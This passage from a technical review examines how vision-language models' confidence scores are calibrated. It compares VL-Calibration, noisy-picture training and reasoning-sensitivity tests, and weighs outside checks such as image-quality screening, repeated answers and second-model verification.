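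This visual estimate accounts for most of the improvement over earlier training with a single confidence score. That earlier training had already cut the 4-billion-parameter model's average calibration error from 0.421 to 0.167. Splitting the score in two left the error at 0.164. Adding the visual estimate lowered it to 0.121, and heavier penalties for visually uncertain words in wrong responses lowered it to 0.098.

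The table compares the original models with the ones that Xiao and colleagues trained.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 13 benchmarks | 51.6% → 72.7% | 0.524 → 0.763 | 0.421 → 0.098 |
| 8 billion parameters, 13 benchmarks | 61.0% → 76.1% | 0.553 → 0.764 | 0.401 → 0.071 |
| 4 billion parameters, counting | 92.0% → 93.5% | 0.517 → 0.797 | 0.025 → 0.035 |
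| 4 billion parameters, MMMU-Pro | 24.9% → 45.8% | 0.610 → 0.735 | 0.474 → 0.335 |

Unlike rescaling, this training improves the order of the scores. On the counting benchmark, the AUROC rose from about chance to 0.797 while calibration error got slightly worse, so calibration error alone doesn't show the improvement. MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, still had the largest error. Most of the accuracy gain isn't specific to VL-Calibration, because the earlier single-score training had already reached 70.4%.

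The trained model is also much less confident when the image is missing. On mathematics questions with their figures removed, its average confidence was 22%, compared with 70% for the original model. With the figures in place, the trained model's average confidence was 83%.

Even with an AUROC of 0.76, cutting the trained 4-billion-parameter model's error rate to 5% would probably mean discarding between 28% and 52% of its right answers, judging by Yona and colleagues' simulation.

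Another weakness of the visual estimate on filtered questions is that it measures whether a description depends on the picture, not whether the description is right. A model that misreads "cirto" in a jagged speech bubble as "Grito" may depend heavily on the picture, because the bubble's shape suggests a shout. Hiding most of the picture would change the model's output, and its probability would be concentrated on "Grito", so the estimate could reward high visual confidence in the wrong word. Xiao and colleagues tested the estimate on 1,500 image descriptions marked by another model. It separated right descriptions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.746, which leaves room for many such cases.

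### Training on clean and noisy pictures

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of pictures, one clean and one with noise over the part that mattered for the question. The reward favoured lower confidence on the noisy picture, high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Du and colleagues computed confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model for a number.

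On Math-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with images, adding noise lowered the trained model's confidence about four times as much as the original model's. Covering part of the picture or changing the viewpoint also lowered the trained model's confidence, though these changes had hardly affected the original model.

On the clean pictures, the AUROC rose only from 0.548 to 0.594 after training, accuracy rose from 23.0% to 26.4%, and calibration error fell from 0.646 to 0.622. If the model was overconfident throughout and these figures cover the same problems, its mean confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error, or about 88% before training and 89% afterwards. The small fall in calibration error would then come entirely from better answers. A model can learn to respond to noise and still be just as confident when it misreads a clean picture.

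### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

If VL-Calibration makes a model judge its own description, changing the description should change the score. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the model's description, reasoning or answer with a different version and leaving everything else unchanged. The table shows how often the replacement hardly changed the confidence of the 4-billion-parameter models, with ranges across four mathematics benchmarks.

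| Part replaced | Original model | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Not all of these cases are failures, because two different descriptions can be equally accurate, and the confidence should then stay the same. But the training made the model less sensitive to its description, which is the part the visual score is supposed to assess. The change was smaller in the model with 8 billion parameters, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

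Yang and colleagues then hid a growing share of what the model had written. Its confidence fell modestly as they hid up to three quarters of the text, then rose again when they hid all of it. The picture and the question alone were apparently enough for the model to give a high confidence score.

They also compared confidence just before and after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". At least one such phrase appeared in 57% of the trained model's responses and 22% of the original's. Confidence moved by no more than 0.02 in 49% of cases for the trained model and 78.5% for the original. The trained model's confidence therefore moved by more than 0.02 more often, but neither model's confidence fell systematically. It shouldn't fall every time, since some rechecks presumably confirm the answer.

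Yang and colleagues propose two scores to measure the problem, each ranging from −1 to 1. TGS-self is the model's average confidence when it can use its own written reasoning, minus its average confidence when that reasoning is hidden. TGS-pair is the model's average confidence given a good version of the description, reasoning or answer, minus its average confidence given a version with one deliberate error, such as a wrong colour or an arithmetic mistake.

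For the 8-billion-parameter model, VL-Calibration cut the calibration error on ten benchmarks from 0.402 to 0.081. But TGS-self also fell from 0.079 to −0.018, and TGS-pair from 0.084 to 0.065, so a deliberate error lowered the trained model's confidence by only 6.5 percentage points on average. Errors in the description had the least effect.

TGS-self is limited as evidence because it averages over right and wrong answers, so a value near zero doesn't show that a model ignores its reasoning. Suppose a model gets 75% of its answers right and gives them all 75% confidence when its reasoning is hidden. With the reasoning visible, it gives 90% to the right answers and 30% to the wrong ones. Its average confidence is still 75%, so TGS-self is zero, even though the reasoning has let the model separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly.

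TGS-pair avoids this problem by directly comparing a good version with a bad one. But a false detail in a description doesn't always make the final answer less likely to be right, so a perfect judge wouldn't score 1 either.

A confidence score can be useful even if it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. Suppose a model gets 95% of 500 simple photographs right and 45% of 500 crowded ones, and always states 95% confidence for the simple ones and 45% for the crowded ones. Its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is about 0.80, higher than VL-Calibration's average, even though it never assesses an individual answer. A gate with a 90% threshold would accept the answers on simple photographs, 5% of which would be wrong, and send the crowded photographs to a person.

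But this gate accepts all 25 errors on simple photographs, and an adversarial filter could build a whole test from questions that cause such errors. The mug photograph looks simple, so the model states 95% confidence whether or not it has counted the mugs correctly. Even VL-Calibration's AUROC of 0.797 on counting could come partly from learning that crowded scenes are harder. A better test would sample many answers to the same question and check whether confidence is lower when the answer is wrong.

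### Checks outside the model

An image-quality test can catch a problem that doesn't show in the model's confidence. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before running the model in systems that may receive very dark photographs, but did not test this. Measuring brightness would probably flag photographs darkened to 15% of their original level, where both of Ferdous's models failed without warning. It would do little for filtered questions such as the mugs, because people can see the answer in those pictures.

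Asking again in a slightly different form can expose an unstable answer. Even with unchanged wording, a two-answer check cut GPT-5's errors on factual text questions by about two thirds. For filtered questions with images, the nearest evidence is Humanity's First Exam, where the best models scored lower when they had to answer close variants consistently. That result shows that disagreement between answers would expose some errors, but Kelly and colleagues did not measure how many right answers such a check would reject. The check would also miss the wrong answer "Grito", which four models repeated on every try.

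Du and colleagues include a check aimed at errors like this. The model answers from both the clean picture and a noisy copy, and the method favours answers that are more likely with the clean picture. With their setting, it scores each answer by raising its probability given the clean picture to the power 1.5, then dividing by the square root of its probability given the noisy copy.

In the earlier invented example, the odds for "grito" over "cirto" were 1,000 to 1 before the model used the image and 50 to 1 afterwards. If the noisy copy leaves the model with 1,000 to 1, the new odds are

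$$\frac{50^{1.5}}{1000^{0.5}} \approx 11.$$

The model's confidence in "grito" drops from 98% to about 92%, so it still gives the wrong word. If the clean picture had brought the odds on "grito" down to 5 to 1, the correction would have favoured "cirto" by nearly 3 to 1. The method can therefore amplify visual evidence that a strong expectation has outweighed, but only if that evidence is present.

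Zooming in may restore some of the warning. If a tool crops a region 224 pixels wide and enlarges it to fill Gemma 3's 896-pixel input, each visual token covers a square 14 of the original pixels wide instead of 56, so a wisp of steam fills a much larger share of a token. Code tools raised scores sharply on ActiveVision, but its designers built tasks to be hard instead of selecting questions that models had failed. A system that zooms in only when its confidence is low will also never zoom in on a confident error.

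A second model can check every answer, at extra cost. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to vote on the smaller model's candidate answers and write critiques, and the smaller model then tried again. Together with the noisy-picture check, this raised accuracy on Math-Vision from 23.0% to 38.0% without training, and to 42.4% with it.

Much of that gain depends on how good the second model is. On a smaller version of the test, a majority vote of the 7-billion-parameter model's own answers got 27.7% right. The full system got 32.6% when the same model was also the checker, and 43.8% when Gemini was. Gemini may have known many of the answers, so these results don't show how well it would catch errors that stronger models share.

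Checking answers with a second model is hard on filtered questions because models tend to share errors. On AdVQA, most other models answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly, so a second model would usually have been wrong, though it could still have given a warning by disagreeing with the first. On the question about the cat's tie, three models answered 1, 1 and 2. A system that sends disagreements to a person would have flagged the question if it compared the first and third models, but would have accepted the wrong answer if it compared the first two.

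Dancette and colleagues tested a trained selector on AdVQA, and it did better than the model's own answer probability. But when half the questions came from AdVQA, a person would still have had to answer about 80% of all questions to keep the error rate at 5%.
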